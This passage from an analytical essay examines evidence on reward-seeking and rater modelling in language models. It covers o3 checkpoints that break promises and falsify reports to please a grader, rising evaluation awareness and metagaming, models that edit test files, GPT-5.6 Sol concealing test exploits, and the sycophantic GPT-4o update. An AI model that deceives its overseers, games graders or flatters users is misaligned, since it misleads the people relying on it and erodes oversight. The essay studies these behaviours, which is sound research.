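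An experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 separates habits from rater modelling more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader scores the model's outputs and so serves as the rater, though in this experiment it was automated. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

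They reasoned that if a model tries to please its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might recognize this as a test. They used fine-tuning instead:

1. **Write documents.** A language model wrote thousands of fictional news articles, memos and papers. Some described what the grader rewards, and others described what a second authority wants, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership. They never showed an AI model acting on this information.
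2. **Train two copies.** One copy of the model read that the grader prefers X and the second authority prefers Y. The other copy read the reverse.
3. **Compare behaviour.** The researchers gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each did X.

The researchers included the second authority because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials without it, models trained to please one authority responded about equally to documents about any authority. Putting the two authorities in conflict removed this ambiguity.

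To compare tasks where X is rare with tasks where it is common, the researchers used log odds:

gap = logit(rate of X when the grader prefers X) − logit(rate of X when the grader prefers Y),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and using the tool to finish the job. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from part of o3's training that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise. The gaps are calculated from these rates.

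| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what its documents said the grader rewards. When they said that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

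In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leadership treats lying as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest refusal, so it made the promise and broke it, calling this "explicit deception". The model predicted its rater's verdict separately from what its developers wanted, and acted on that prediction.

The behavior reversed when the documents did, so it wasn't a fixed habit. This result supports two premises of the argument for a threshold: that a capable policy can represent what its rater will approve of, and that training can reward it for using that representation. Because the documents told the policy what the grader preferred, the result doesn't show that the policy could find mistakes in a person's judgment.

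The researchers also measured the gap at four checkpoints, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to rise during training. The gap between two authorities, neither of which was the grader, changed comparatively little. Of the four evaluations the researchers discuss separately, two showed a strong and nearly steady rise, and the other two showed smaller, less consistent increases.

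This is the closest thing to a curve for rater modelling, and it looks gradual. But it has only four checkpoints, so a sudden jump between two of them would look like a steady climb. Averaging over 14 evaluations could also smooth out a jump if it came at a different time in each. And the curve can't show a collapse in quality, because neither style of quotation mark is better than the other. On honesty, where quality could fall, the researchers compared only the early and late checkpoints.

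The rise might also occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer, which would give them more chances to recall what they had read. Højmark and colleagues found that none of these explanations adequately accounts for it. However, their evidence comes from a single training run, and they concede that the fine-tuning could have changed the model in other ways. The result also doesn't distinguish the effect of optimization pressure from that of capability.

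They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems until the models learned to edit the test files. Even on a harmless choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader much more than the original did. The average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Wu and Tang's models seemed to start cheating as an opportunistic shortcut, without much modelling of an evaluator. The Redwood results suggest that learning to cheat can itself make a model pay more attention to its grader.

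Højmark and colleagues propose tracking the gap during training, because a sudden rise might be a sign that the grader is rewarding something developers didn't intend. They say the idea needs more testing, and they are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

An easier way to look for rater modelling is to read a model's written reasoning. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI examined the same part of o3's training for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. For example, a model on a coding task might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

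One kind of metagaming is evaluation awareness, where the model writes that it seems to be taking a safety test. During the run, o3 went from doing this in 2% of safety tests to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI had described this increase in September 2025. The rate stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

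In the scenario with falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. Incentives also mattered. In another scenario, evaluation awareness increased significantly over the run when the researchers told the model that a high score on a test would block its deployment, but not when they said that a low score would.

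More reasoning about graders did not always lead to worse behaviour. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. This is only weak evidence against the idea that quality collapses as soon as a policy begins to model its overseers, because the rate was high throughout and had less room to rise.

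Evaluation awareness is also a poor measure of how well a policy models the rater. A policy can recognize a test without knowing what mistakes the rater will make, and it can be wrong about what the rater wants. Its reasoning about the rater may be elaborate without being useful. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, when a task touched on reward, produced several layers of reasoning about what someone would want it to think that they wanted it to think.

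Later training changed the picture again. The table compares the end of the capabilities-focused run with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model stopped thinking about its graders or only that it stopped writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. *Training Natural Schemers (2026)* describes a model whose behaviour depended on oversight but which rarely mentioned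 being evaluated.

A fall in written metagaming is therefore ambiguous, while a rise is more informative but may depend on the test. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that their two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But when the researchers changed the models' beliefs, the late checkpoint responded far more than the early one. Someone who only counted written remarks on those tests could have missed this difference between the checkpoints.

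In a separate post on reward-seeking, OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models, including some of Anthropic's, reason about what the grader wants without special prompting. Released models do this much less often in ordinary use. In samples of usage, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of its staff's recent coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT traffic.

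### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

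According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

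OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some thought that the model felt slightly off.
- No pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI went with the positive numbers over the testers' vague doubts, largely because of the signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was the check most like asking the raters, and it favoured a model that OpenAI came to consider worse, so a plot of user approval would have shown an improvement.

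Neither account gives evidence that the model had learned to represent its users. If people give agreeable answers more thumbs-ups, training can make a model more agreeable with everyone. Adaptation to individuals would most likely come from ChatGPT's memory of users. OpenAI says that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

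OpenAI replaced one finished model with another, and users saw none of the versions in between. The change would therefore have seemed sudden to them even if human feedback had failed gradually as capability or optimization pressure increased. The company also changed several parts of the training at once. In its accounts, it doesn't say how sycophantic the model was halfway through training, or would have been with half as much weight on the thumbs-up signal.

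The incident also doesn't fit the premise that overseers can't see bad answers, since OpenAI recognized the problem within about two days. But it did so only after a full release, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a different kind of exploitation when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before publication.

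The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Højmark and colleagues report that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation had mainly been trying to understand how that evaluation's scorer worked.

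By extracting hidden tests, the model was trying to find out how the scorer works, which is part of rater modelling, but it was looking for the contents of a file and did not have to predict a person's errors. Its attempt to cover its tracks suggests rater modelling more strongly, since this makes most sense if somebody might check the work. However, the model could have learned to do this out of habit if obvious cheating had lowered its reward in the past.

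The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, which is outside the range METR considers reliable. According to The Decoder, METR does not consider any of the estimates reliable.

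If the usual measure of capability counts exploits as successes, the policies that exploit most will also appear most capable. To test the threshold claim, researchers would therefore need a separate measure of capability, from tasks where the model cannot cheat.

A record rate of cheating also shows only that this model ranks above earlier ones. The rate could have risen gradually with each new model or jumped with this one, and it depends on how much of the cheating METR could detect. To tell whether the rise was gradual or abrupt, researchers would need earlier models' rates on the same tasks, measured with the same definition of cheating.

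### Incidents without a measured curve

A well-documented incident can show that a kind of failure is possible. The GPT-4o update is strong evidence that ordinary checks can miss a policy that pleases its raters at the expense of quality. Incidents can also suggest what to measure, and this one led OpenAI to plan tests for sycophancy.

Incident reports are much less useful for judging a trend. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation in a million. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, there will be about 500 cases a week. If each person has two, there will be about 1,000, although the model has not changed. The number of reports can also rise because people give models harder tasks or look more closely at the results.

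Incident reports also leave out the failures that matter most to the threshold claim, because nobody reports a bad answer that a policy's raters and developers all approve of. We would therefore expect a record full of clumsy exploits whether policies could produce only clumsy ones or had also started to produce exploits that nobody notices.

The existing cases count against one simple version of the threshold claim, in which policies exploit their raters' weaknesses only once they become very capable. Policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters already exploited those weaknesses, which fits Wentworth's view that exploitation starts before a policy has a full model of its rater. Someone who expects a threshold could reasonably reply that these policies had only learned habits, and that the collapse will come when a policy can work out new ways to fool people. But that reply needs a measurable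 definition of effective rater modelling. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measured is one candidate.

Developers could also plot curves for some past incidents. If OpenAI kept intermediate checkpoints from the GPT-4o update, it could measure sycophancy in each one, then repeat the training with different weights on the thumbs-up signal to see how the failure developed with optimization pressure. Repeating the training on smaller and larger models would show how the failure changed with capability. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the incident includes such measurements.
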